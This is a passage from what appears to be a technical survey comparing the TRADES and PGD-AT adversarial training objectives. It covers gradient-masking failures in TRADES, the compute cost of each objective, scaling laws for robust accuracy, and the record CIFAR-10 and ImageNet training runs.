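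Training details can matter much more than the choice of objective. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, trained the transformer XCiT-S on ImageNet with ε = 4/255. The usual transformer recipe, which alters the training images heavily, gave 28.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Lighter alteration, a larger weight decay and a gradual increase in ε raised this by about 13 percentage points. They tuned the recipe with a smaller network on a 100-class subset, because repeating the search on all of ImageNet would have taken 2,632 hours of TPU time. Comparing objectives on large transformers would require similar amounts of computing time, since a recipe tuned for one objective may not suit the other.

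### When TRADES only looks robust

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that two TRADES runs that differ only in random seed can end very differently. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with β = 3 and a batch size of 256.

| Test | Normal run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 24.4% | 28.7% |
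| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

The failed network looks better than the normal one until it is tested with AutoAttack. The Square Attack result explains why. Square Attack does not use gradients, so it should find fewer adversarial examples than an attack that does. When it finds many more, the gradients must be misleading. This problem, called gradient masking, leaves the network just as easy to fool for an attacker who ignores gradients.

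Li and colleagues link the failure to the way TRADES compares the network's predictions on clean and attacked images. The attack looks for an image that makes the two predictions differ, and the update then pulls them together. Training can reduce the difference by making the network robust, or by making the loss surface so jagged that ten gradient steps fail to find an effective attack. In one failed run, accuracy on the attacked training images briefly exceeded accuracy on the clean ones, so the attack was helping the network. The gradient of the divergence term spiked in the epoch when the failure began, while the gradient of the clean cross-entropy stayed steady.

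To detect the problem during training, they used a quantity called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. It measures how much further the attack could raise the loss if the gradient at its final point were accurate everywhere within the budget:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^K) = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle x^K - x,\; g\rangle, \qquad g = \nabla_{x^K} L,$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries and the angle brackets multiply matching entries and add the results. Take an image with two pixel values, a budget of 8 levels and a final gradient of (2, −1). If the attack has moved the values by +8 and −8, FOSC is 24 − 24 = 0, and there is nothing left to gain. If it has moved both by +8, FOSC is 24 − 8 = 16, because the second value is at the wrong end of its range. In failed runs FOSC rose sharply while accuracy under ten-step PGD hardly moved.

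Li and colleagues' finding is compatible with an earlier analysis that seems to point the other way. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that clean cross-entropy dominates the TRADES loss in the first epochs, which keeps its gradients relatively stable, but the failure that Li and colleagues examined most closely began at epoch 102 of 200.

### Settings that trigger the failure

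Li and colleagues counted a run as failed if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least eight percentage points higher than under Square Attack. They counted failures in ten runs on CIFAR-100 with a constant learning rate of 0.1.

| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A low β, a small batch and a high learning rate each made failure more likely. With β = 3 and batches of 128, lowering the learning rate to 0.01 eliminated the failures. Failures were less common on datasets with fewer classes. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 256, one run in six failed with β = 1 and none failed with β = 3 or 6. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, all three runs failed with β = 3 and none failed with β = 6.

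Reducing the learning rate during training, as most projects do, helped only partly. Under such a schedule, all three CIFAR-100 runs with β = 1 failed, while none of the three with β = 3 did. The failed networks averaged 28.8% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

The CIFAR-10 comparisons by Pang and colleagues and by Gowal and colleagues avoid this problem because both used strong attacks to test their models. Results with β = 1 that were measured only with PGD deserve more caution, including the β = 1 row in the original TRADES comparison and some of the YOPO speed-ups.

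### Repairing a run

Some failed runs recovered without help. Li and colleagues noticed that clean training accuracy dipped when this happened, and they suggest that a difficult batch had caused an unusually large weight update, which moved the network off the jagged part of the loss surface. Their remedy produces such a jolt on purpose:

1. After each epoch, attack the validation images and compute FOSC.
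2. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, do not save that epoch's network as the best so far.
3. Add random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch.

This raised average AutoAttack accuracy on previously failed seeds from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as the 20.1% of normal runs. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 27.6% to 24.5%, also the normal level. The remedy adds very little computation because the noise affects only about 5% of the batches in one epoch and the validation attack already supplies most of what FOSC needs. Adversarial weight perturbation, another technique for smoothing the loss surface, did not work.

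The second step matters because training programs usually save the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD. Gradient masking raises that accuracy, so this method tends to select a masked network.

### The price of a failed run

A failed ten-step TRADES run wastes 27 passes per image per epoch, nearly seven times the four extra passes that TRADES needs compared with PGD-AT. If one TRADES run in ten fails, nobody notices until the end, and the only remedy is to start again, the expected compute for a usable model is 1/0.9 times that of a single run. If PGD-AT never fails, this raises the compute for TRADES from 1.17 to 1.30 times that of PGD-AT. With seven failures in ten, the ratio would be 3.9.

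When a model can be trained only once, frequent checks during training are more useful than average results. Running Square Attack on a few hundred validation images every few epochs needs only forward passes. If the program also keeps older checkpoints, it can resume from one saved before a failure and lose a few epochs instead of the whole run.

Large runs on CIFAR-10 have mostly used safe settings, such as the β = 5 and at least 1,024 images per update used by Bartoldson and colleagues. Failure is more likely when someone shrinks the batch to fit in memory. Gradient accumulation or the split backward pass would save memory without reducing the number of images per update. Li and colleagues tested only ResNet-18, so the failure rate for large networks, or for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, is unknown.

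### Spending the same computation on PGD-AT

Nearly all these comparisons used the same number of attack steps for both objectives, so TRADES required about 17% more computation per epoch. Teymourian and colleagues followed this convention in 2026, running TRADES with ten steps and β = 6. To match the computation, PGD-AT would need two more steps or 17% more epochs.

Gowal and colleagues varied the steps and epochs of PGD-AT separately, which is not the same experiment but gives results on either side of the answer. The table lists each model's total computation relative to the ten-step baseline, calculated from the pass counts, followed by its clean and robust accuracy.

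| Training | Computation | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, 10 steps | 1.00 | 84.85%, 50.80% | 90.93%, 58.41% |
| PGD-AT, 16 steps | 1.52 | 85.90%, 51.31% | 90.73%, 58.87% |
| PGD-AT, 10 steps, twice the epochs | 2.00 | 83.11%, 50.16% | 91.09%, 56.98% |
| PGD-AT, 10 steps, ε = 9.6/255 in training | 1.00 | 83.60%, 51.81% | 89.39%, 58.77% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 1.17 | 82.74%, 51.91% | 88.36%, 59.45% |

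Sixteen-step PGD-AT used 30% more computation than TRADES but was 0.6 points less robust in both data settings. Doubling the epochs made PGD-AT worse because of robust overfitting. The extra computation TRADES uses therefore doesn't fully explain its robustness gain, although 0.6 points is only about two and a half times the spread between baseline runs.

Training PGD-AT with a slightly larger ε than the one used for testing adds no computation and brought its results closer to those of TRADES. On CIFAR-10 alone, it gave 51.81% robust accuracy, within 0.1 points of TRADES, and clean accuracy was 0.9 points higher. Part of the benefit of TRADES is therefore a different balance between clean and robust accuracy, which PGD-AT can also reach by other means. Raising the training ε helped TRADES less reliably. With ε = 8.8/255, its robust accuracy rose to 52.80% on CIFAR-10 alone but fell to 59.21%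 with the extra images.

Averaging the weights over the course of training is another option that takes little extra compute. It raised the robust accuracy of PGD-AT by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 alone and by 0.7 with the extra images, about as much as TRADES did. Gowal and colleagues combined the two methods in their best models.

The remaining alternative is a larger network. Comparing objectives across a range of sizes takes many more models, such as the 320 that Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues trained, but the runs by Pang and colleagues allow one such comparison. With the higher weight decay and training mode, doubling the width of WideResNet-34-10 raised PGD-AT's accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.19% to 53.26% and took roughly four times the computation. TRADES reached 53.83% on the narrower network with 17% more computation than PGD-AT, but its clean accuracy was 84.04%, compared with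 86.97% for the wider PGD-AT network.

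## Studies that vary model size, data and compute

Nobody has published separate scaling laws for TRADES and PGD-AT, so it is unclear whether TRADES keeps its gain of one to two points of robust accuracy in much larger training runs. In the largest comparison of the two, which covered 320 models, the choice of loss mattered less once training used synthetic data. The most detailed scaling law is based only on TRADES runs. If it also held for PGD-AT, using the computation saved by switching from TRADES would raise robust accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point.

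A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size, the amount of training data or the total computation. Researchers use these laws to plan runs that are too expensive to repeat.

### A grid of 320 models

Debenedetti and colleagues varied six settings on CIFAR-10.

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Loss | PGD-AT, TRADES |
| Network | WideResNet-28-10, 34-10, 34-20 and 70-16 (36 to 266 million parameters) |
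| Activation function | ReLU, GELU |
| Attack steps (K) | 1, 2, 5, 7, 10 |
| Schedule | 100 epochs, or 400 epochs with averaged weights |
| Synthetic images | None, one million |

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and GELU is a smooth alternative. The options have 320 possible combinations and there are 320 models, so the design appears to include one model per combination. If so, it contains 160 pairs of models that differ only in the loss. Training all 320 models took more than 10,000 GPU-hours.

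Debenedetti and colleagues fitted a second model, built from 50 small decision trees, to 70% of the runs to predict AutoAttack accuracy from the settings. It predicted the other 30% accurately. They then ranked the settings by how much the predictions depended on each. Synthetic data, the loss and the number of parameters ranked highest. The ranking does not show which loss was better or by how many points, and they do not give the average difference between the two losses.

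How much the loss mattered depended on the data. In runs without synthetic images, AutoAttack accuracy varied widely, and both the loss and weight averaging made a large difference. In runs with a million synthetic images, accuracy varied less and network size mattered more.

The results from Debenedetti and colleagues suggest, but don't establish, that TRADES loses its advantage when data is plentiful. The variation they describe comes from several settings at once, including the number of attack steps. They also ran each combination only once and give no confidence intervals. Gowal and colleagues, who isolated the effect of the loss, found that TRADES gained almost as much with half a million extra images as without them.

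### A compute exponent of 0.01

To find out how much computation helps, Debenedetti and colleagues divided the range of training FLOPs into 19 bins and took the most robust model from each. They then fitted a power law to these models:

$$\text{AutoAttack accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}.$$

The fit had an R² of 0.76, so it accounts for about three-quarters of the variation among the best models. With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or 1.023, which would raise a model from 60% to 61.4%. Because the published exponent is given to only one significant digit, the true gain could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 points. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to FLOPs, with an exponent of 0.95.

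On this curve, the 17% of extra computation that ten-step TRADES needs would raise robust accuracy by about 0.1 points. TRADES gained at least ten times that in most of the controlled comparisons on WideResNets, so extra computation can't fully explain its advantage there. However, the curve pools both losses and mixes the effects of larger networks, longer attacks and longer schedules. Some of these may use computation inefficiently, which would make the exponent look worse than it needs to be. Debenedetti and colleagues note that accuracy grew faster with compute when they used synthetic data.

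### Five-step TRADES against seven-step PGD-AT

Comparing five-step TRADES with seven-step PGD-AT would bear directly on the computing cost of TRADES, because both use the same computation, 17 forward passes per image. No other two attack lengths in the grid match this way. With four networks, two activation functions, two schedules and two amounts of data, the grid should contain 32 such pairs of models.

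Debenedetti and colleagues do not report this comparison, but they say in a later version of their paper that the data are public, so others could make the comparison. Averaging over 32 pairs would remove much of the noise. If robust accuracy varied from run to run by about 0.23 points, as it did for the PGD-AT baseline of Gowal and colleagues, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.06 points. Matching the pairs by pass count would be better than matching them by recorded FLOPs, which probably understate the computation in TRADES.

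Even a precise answer would apply only to this training code, which did not reproduce an important earlier result. One combination in the grid copies a published recipe: WideResNet-70-16 with GELU, a million synthetic images, ten-step TRADES and 400 epochs with averaged weights. The original model reached 63.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the copy reached 59.92% and the best of all 320 models reached 60.14%. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote their code from scratch, guided by the published descriptions and code, and double-checked it but did not find the cause of the gap.

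The shortfall of 3.66 points is larger than any gain TRADES made in the controlled comparisons on WideResNets. If the shortfall comes from a detail that affects one loss more than the other, it could distort the comparison between them. Debenedetti and colleagues took the failure as a sign that the best published methods depend on fine details of the training set-up.

### A scaling law for TRADES

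Bartoldson and colleagues kept the objective fixed and varied the scale much further. They trained 238 models with ten-step TRADES and β = 5, using more than $10^{22}$ FLOPs in total. For the scaling laws, they trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images each. Apart from rare repeats, each image appeared only once in a run, so larger datasets added new images rather than more passes over the same ones.

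The study also varied image quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID is better. The seven sets of images had FIDs ranging from 1.65 to 35.54.

Their main formula has one term for the model, one for the data and one that neither can reduce:

$$\mathcal{L}(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}} + \frac{B_F}{D^{\alpha_D}} + E_F.$$

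$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. $\mathcal{L}$ is the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack. The fitted constants are $A = 6.69$, $\alpha_N = 0.24$ and $\alpha_D = 0.23$, and the other two depend on the FID, written $F$:

$$B_F = 9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}, \qquad E_F = 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

These are 9.89 and 0.48 for perfect synthetic images ($F = 0$), and about 7.53 and 0.56 for the study's best images ($F = 1.65$). Poorer images therefore raise the minimum loss and reduce the part of the loss that more data can remove.

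Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the main constants to runs on one set of images, then fitted the effect of image quality to runs on three other sets. The formula also predicted the losses on two held-out sets. They excluded networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, because these did worse than the formula predicted. This left 28 of the 40 runs for fitting the main constants. Including the excluded runs changed the constants only slightly. For example, $A$ became 7.6 and $\alpha_N$ became 0.25.

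### FLOPs per parameter and image

The computation for a run follows a simple rule:

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,N D.$$

The rule was never off by more than 1% in over 9,000 measurements from their runs. For ordinary language model training, the usual constant is 6, with $D$ counted in tokens. Adversarial training accounts for a factor of nine, since a ten-step TRADES iteration takes 27 forward passes instead of 3.

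Most of the remaining difference comes from the type of network. A WideResNet applies each weight at many positions in the image, so a forward pass takes about 290 FLOPs per parameter (7822/27). The figures from Debenedetti and colleagues for WideResNet-28-10 give 292.

For PGD-AT the constant should be 23/27 as large, or about 6,663. Bartoldson and colleagues did not measure it.

### Splitting a budget between model and data

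With a formula for the loss and another for the computation, one can work out the best network size for any budget. Minimising the loss while holding $ND$ fixed gives

$$N^* = G\left(\frac{\text{FLOPs}}{7822}\right)^{0.48}, \qquad D^* = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{\text{FLOPs}}{7822}\right)^{0.52}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha_N A}{\alpha_D B_F}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha_N+\alpha_D}}.$$

Both exponents are close to one half, so the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. With a hundred times the computation, the network should be about ten times as large and the dataset should have about ten times as many images. The best split changes when the images are of low quality. Another method in the paper, which takes the best sizes directly from the training curves, gave a model exponent of 0.73 for the worst set of images and 0.56 for one of the best.

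By this standard, earlier record models were too large for their budgets. In 2023 Wang and colleagues trained WideResNet-70-16, with 267 million parameters, for 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images, or 100 million in total, and it reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. For the same computation, the rounded constants above give about 93 million parameters and 287 million images. Bartoldson and colleagues used their exact fit to choose WideResNet-82-8, with 79 million parameters. It reached 71.59% on the same budget and needs less than a third as much computation to classify an image.

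They also matched the old record for robust accuracy with 20% fewer training FLOPs by choosing the right network size. Switching from ten-step TRADES to ten-step PGD-AT would have saved 15%.

Reaching a given loss takes only slightly more computation when the network is somewhat smaller or larger than optimal. A network half the optimal size, trained on more images, needs about 10% more. The smaller network can be worthwhile if it will classify many images after training.

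### The record model and the predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues used the law to plan their largest run, a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters trained on 500 million images. These came from 300 million unique synthetic images, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. The model reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. By the rule above, training it took about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs.

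More scale should keep helping, but less and less. To turn losses into accuracies, they fitted a straight line to their runs:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,\mathcal{L}.$$

Accuracy here is measured under the 40-step PGD attack and tends to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack. With unlimited scale and perfect synthetic images, the loss would fall to 0.48 and accuracy would level off at 89.8%. With the best images available in the study, the limits would be a loss of 0.56 and an accuracy of about 84%. Even with perfect images, reaching the human level of around 90% would take an estimated $10^{30}$ FLOPs, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of the time.

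The ceiling is less certain than it looks, because the formula includes a minimum loss by design and so always predicts a plateau. Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated with two other methods. At $10^{25}$ FLOPs and an FID of 1.76, the main formula predicts a loss of 0.61, which their line converts to 80% accuracy. A more complex formula predicts a loss of 0.63 (79% accuracy), and a plain power law with no minimum predicts 0.50 (88%).

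Separate evidence suggests that 100% robust accuracy is out of reach. Three members of the research team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled the record model. Assuming they would have classified the rest correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%. Using their answers and GPT-4's, Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled class. In some of these, the attack had made a different animal visible. Without the 727 images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.5%. Three team members are a small sample, but the result suggests that part of the remaining error comes from the test images and not the training method.

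### Why the two studies disagree about compute

According to Debenedetti and colleagues, ten times the computation adds about 1.4 points at an accuracy of 60%. Under the scaling law from Bartoldson and colleagues, the same increase in computation adds about 3 points when the number of parameters and the number of images, initially 267 million and 100 million, grow by the same factor.

The most likely reason is that Bartoldson and colleagues added new images whenever they lengthened a run. Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million synthetic images, so most of their extra computation went into larger networks, longer attacks and repeated passes over the same images.

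*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) separated the effect of data from that of computation by training networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more epochs on the smaller subsets so that every run used the same computation. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which a proof rules out any successful attack within the perturbation budget. Extra computation without extra data helped much less, with diminishing returns. The networks could fit the training images almost perfectly even under attack, so they were limited by data rather than capacity. The study used neither TRADES nor PGD-AT. Its networks have layers that limit how far any change to the image can move the output, and it measured changes by Euclidean distance instead of by the largest change to a pixel.

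### What the saving from PGD-AT would buy

The rule for FLOPs shows how the difference between the objectives grows. The table covers the smallest run behind the scaling law, a run the size of the 2023 record, and the current record.

| Parameters (N) | Images (D) | TRADES | PGD-AT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 5 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 267 million | 100 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ |
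| 366 million | 500 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2.1 × 10²⁰ |

The TRADES figures come from the fitted rule, and the PGD-AT figures are 23/27 of them. TRADES therefore takes 1.17 times as much compute as PGD-AT in every row, but the absolute difference grows in proportion to $ND$, by a factor of about 6,000 from the top row to the bottom row. On the record run, that difference is as large as the total compute for the TRADES run in the middle row.

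If someone planned the middle run with TRADES, then switched to PGD-AT and used the saved compute to scale up, the product $ND$ could grow by 17%. An even split would allow about 8% more parameters and 8% more images. With the best synthetic images, the law gives the following:

| | 267 million parameters, 100 million images | 289 million parameters, 108 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | 0.0635 | 0.0623 |
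| Data term | 0.1088 | 0.1068 |
| Minimum loss | 0.5610 | 0.5610 |
| Total loss | 0.7333 | 0.7301 |
| Predicted robust accuracy | 70.8% | 71.0% |

The reducible part of the loss (the sum of the first two terms) falls by about 2%, and robust accuracy rises by 0.24 points. Using the whole saving for images would raise robust accuracy by 0.30 points instead, because the network is already too large for its dataset.

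Under the same scaling law, gaining a full point of robust accuracy at this scale takes about twice the computation. TRADES takes 17% more computation than PGD-AT, so it would be the more efficient way to gain robustness if it were still one point more robust here, as it was in the tests by Gowal and colleagues. The two methods would be equally efficient if that advantage shrank to about a quarter of a point. This comparison counts only robust accuracy, and TRADES usually loses some clean accuracy.

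All of this is calculated rather than measured in experiments. A serious weakness is that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the law only to TRADES runs, and it predicts the TRADES loss. PGD-AT could have different constants, exponents or ceiling, so the law can't predict how a PGD-AT model would do.

A small difference in $\alpha_D$ would be enough to change the answer. If it were 0.24 instead of 0.23 and nothing else changed, the predicted accuracy of the middle run would rise by 1.4 points, almost six times the gain from the saved computation. Whether TRADES is worth using in a large run therefore depends much more on how accuracy scales with data under each objective than on the four extra passes.

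### Vision transformers at larger scale

By 2025, vision transformers had caught up with WideResNets in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained two networks for different numbers of epochs, using ten-step TRADES with β = 3 and 50 million synthetic images. The times in the table are calculated from the training speeds they report for a TPU v4-256 system, assuming 50,000 images per epoch.

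| Network | Epochs | Time | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2, 85 million parameters | 2,000 | 2.6 hours | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 7.9 hours | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2, 302 million parameters | 2,000 | 8.5 hours | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 42.7 hours | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The last model is 1.3 points more robust than the record WideResNet, even though Wu and colleagues used fewer unique images, and of lower quality. As of April 2026, however, RobustBench, a public leaderboard for AutoAttack results, still ranked the WideResNet first and did not list the transformers.

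For ViT-B/2, training three times as long added 1.2 points. Moving to the larger network took slightly more time and added 0.9 points. The four runs imply a gain of 0.5 to 1.2 points for each doubling of training time, close to what the WideResNet law predicts. Wu and colleagues did not fit a scaling law, and four runs are too few for one.

They did not train with PGD-AT, but they varied β, which gives some indication of how much the TRADES penalty matters with this much data. On ViT-B/2, raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, while AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%. In the original TRADES experiments, which used no extra data, raising β from 1 to 5 added 6 points of robust accuracy. The comparison is loose because the networks, attacks and ranges of β differ, but it fits Debenedetti and colleagues' finding that the loss matters less when synthetic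 data is available. It also suggests that large TRADES runs may be able to use a lower β and keep more clean accuracy, if training does not fail in the way Li and colleagues described.

### Language models and other scaling results

Researchers have recently studied how much adversarial training a larger language model needs to become as robust as a smaller one. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues (2025) found that larger models used compute less efficiently during adversarial training. For all the models they studied, adding compute to attacks brought faster gains than adding it to adversarial training, although they think larger models might eventually give the defender an advantage.

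In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) fitted a power law to public data on adversarially trained text classifiers built from the Pythia language models. The computation needed to bring the attack's success rate below 10% grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is model size, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. At that rate, a model ten times as large would need about four times the computation. Each training example takes about ten times as much computation on the larger model, so that model would need about 40% as many examples. Canale cautions that the training recipe varied with model size, which could affect the exponent.

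This kind of law would be a natural way to compare TRADES and PGD-AT. The ratio between their compute per image is the same at every model size, so any difference between their exponents would have to come from the number of images each needs to reach the target. Canale's data does not separate the two objectives.

Results for models without adversarial training are a poor guide to models trained with it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on changes such as geometric masks, image corruptions and unusual artistic styles. Ten times the training data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2 points on average, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4. These attacks had no ε limit and did not use the models' gradients. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so the simple fits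 behind these figures partly mix the effects of model size and data.

### The cost of fitting both laws

None of these studies fits separate scaling laws to TRADES and PGD-AT. Debenedetti et al. trained with both but fitted a single curve to the pooled results. Bartoldson et al. and Wu et al. trained only with TRADES.

Fitting the same formula to PGD-AT would mean repeating at least the 40 runs behind the main constants. Based on the pass count, these would take about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, as much as training the record model. The code released by Bartoldson (2024) already includes the steps for deriving the scaling laws. The two fits would have to predict accuracy under the same attack, because the two methods' losses are on different scales.

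A first step that takes less compute would be to split the 320 existing models by objective and fit a curve to each group. The curves could show whether the gap between the objectives narrows as networks grow from 36 to 266 million parameters, but not what happens with 100 million synthetic images, because the existing runs used at most a million.

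## What the largest training runs used

The most robust CIFAR-10 models were trained with TRADES and ten attack steps, while the largest ImageNet runs with a known loss used PGD-AT with one to three steps. ImageNet is the field's standard large dataset, with about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two objectives at that scale, so researchers' choices don't show which one works better. A plausible reason for choosing PGD-AT on ImageNet is that TRADES adds proportionally more computation when there are fewer attack steps. It needs 17% more passes than PGD-AT at ten steps, but 44% more at three steps and 80% more at one.

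### Six large runs

On CIFAR-10, each record built on an earlier one. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues kept the training pipeline of a 2021 paper almost unchanged but replaced its synthetic images with better ones. Bartoldson and colleagues scaled up this approach. Wu, Song and colleagues also followed it closely, to compare vision transformers fairly with WideResNets.

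*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) was the first paper to scale PGD-AT to ImageNet, using 53 machines and batches of 1,600 images. In 2023, Liu and colleagues trained robust versions of many image classifiers for *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. The same year, Singh, Croce and Hein compared transformers with ConvNeXts, a modern family of convolutional networks, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. They found that small changes to the architecture had a large effect on robustness. The change with the largest effect was using a few convolutions instead of the layer that cuts the image into patches. The largest run by far is AdvXL, which Wang, Li and colleagues describe in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024).

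The table counts an image again each time the network trains on it.

| Dataset and source | Network | Parameters | Loss | Attack steps (K) | Images seen | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wang, Pang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | TRADES | 10 | 100 million | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | TRADES | 10 | 500 million | 73.71% |
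| CIFAR-10, Wu, Song and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 302 million | TRADES | 10 | 500 million | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | 198 million | PGD-AT | 3 | 128 million | 57.7% |
| ImageNet, Liu and colleagues | Swin-L | 197 million | PGD-AT | 3 | 384 million | 59.6% |
| ImageNet, AdvXL | ViT-g/14 | 1,013 million | PGD-AT | 2, then 3 | 5.17 billion | 71.0% |

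The attack steps for Singh and colleagues and for Liu and colleagues come from the comparison by Wang, Li and colleagues. The image count for Singh and colleagues excludes images used in the ordinary training of their starting weights. Accuracies on the two datasets are not comparable because ε is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes.

RobustBench adds less evidence than its length suggests, because many entries build on the same earlier work. Of the ten best CIFAR-10 entries in April 2026, two come from Bartoldson and colleagues, including the one in first place, two come from Wang, Pang and colleagues, and two add an operator called MeanSparse to networks that others had already trained. Two more are ensembles built around a robust network. The ninth entry uses the decoupled KL loss, which is derived from TRADES. It reached 67.73% robust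 accuracy on WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million synthetic images, compared with 67.31% for TRADES with the same network and number of images.

The ImageNet leaderboard is also incomplete. As of the end of August 2025, RobustBench had not updated its repository since March. Its top entry was a Swin-L trained with a method called MIMIR, at 59.68%, just ahead of the Swin-L from Liu and colleagues. AdvXL had reported 71.0% in 2024 but was not in the table. Researchers submit models themselves, so a model may be missing only because nobody submitted it.

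### Better synthetic images on CIFAR-10

The recent CIFAR-10 records used the same loss but different training images. Wang, Pang and colleagues generated theirs with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step. They replaced DDPM, the diffusion model in the pipeline they inherited, with EDM, a newer one whose images have a better FID.

Two WideResNet-70-16 models listed by Wu, Song and colleagues show how much the choice of generated images mattered. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues trained the first in 2021 on 100 million DDPM images, and it reached 66.11% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained the second on only 50 million EDM images, with the same batch size and number of epochs. It reached 70.69%, and its clean accuracy was 4.5 points higher. The 4.6-point gain in robust accuracy is more than twice the largest gain that Pang, Yang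 and colleagues measured when they switched from PGD-AT to TRADES.

Transformers depend on synthetic images even more. Wu, Song and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of real and generated images and tested it with a 40-step PGD attack. Its accuracy under attack was 56.9% when trained on CIFAR-10 images alone, 73.6% on generated images alone, and 73.8% on the best mixture, which was 90% generated.

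Some of this gain may not carry over to new photographs. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) found that the test images with the closest synthetic matches benefited most. Training on only the 1% of synthetic images most similar to the test images could give about the same robustness as training on all of them. The paper concludes that current benchmarks may overestimate how well robustness generalises.

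Selecting that 1% requires access to the test images, so it is not a practical way to save computation. The result does suggest that larger synthetic datasets may help because they contain more near-copies of the test images. That would affect TRADES and PGD-AT alike if both trained on the same images, but it would make CIFAR-10 records a weaker guide to how well either objective would work on other datasets.

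### AdvXL's two-stage training

AdvXL reduces the computation adversarial training needs per image so that it can use far more images. By default, it pre-trains a vision transformer for a long time on 112 × 112 pixel images with a one-step attack, then fine-tunes it briefly on 224 × 224 pixel images with a three-step attack. Halving the width and height leaves a quarter as many patches, which cuts the computation per pass by about 75%.

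Wang, Li and colleagues tested these choices on ViT-B/16, a transformer with about 87 million parameters, using ImageNet alone. They measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 4/255. The table shows how image size in pre-training affected the model after fine-tuning on full-size images.

| Pre-training image size | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
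| 224 × 224 | 1.00 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| 160 × 160 | 0.50 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| 112 × 112 | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 96 × 96 | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |

They also tried keeping the images at full size and hiding some of the patches, but this worked less well for the same computation. Shrinking the image gave 52.5% robust accuracy, compared with 49.3% for keeping one large block of patches and 46.5% for hiding a random 75% of the patches. They attribute the difference to shrinking losing less information.

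A second set of runs varied the number of attack steps in one stage at a time, with the other kept at its default. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Attack steps (K) | Varied in pre-training | Varied in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0%, 52.5% | 75.0%, 50.6% |
| 2 | 72.1%, 52.6% | 73.2%, 52.3% |
| 3 | 71.8%, 52.5% | 73.0%, 52.5% |

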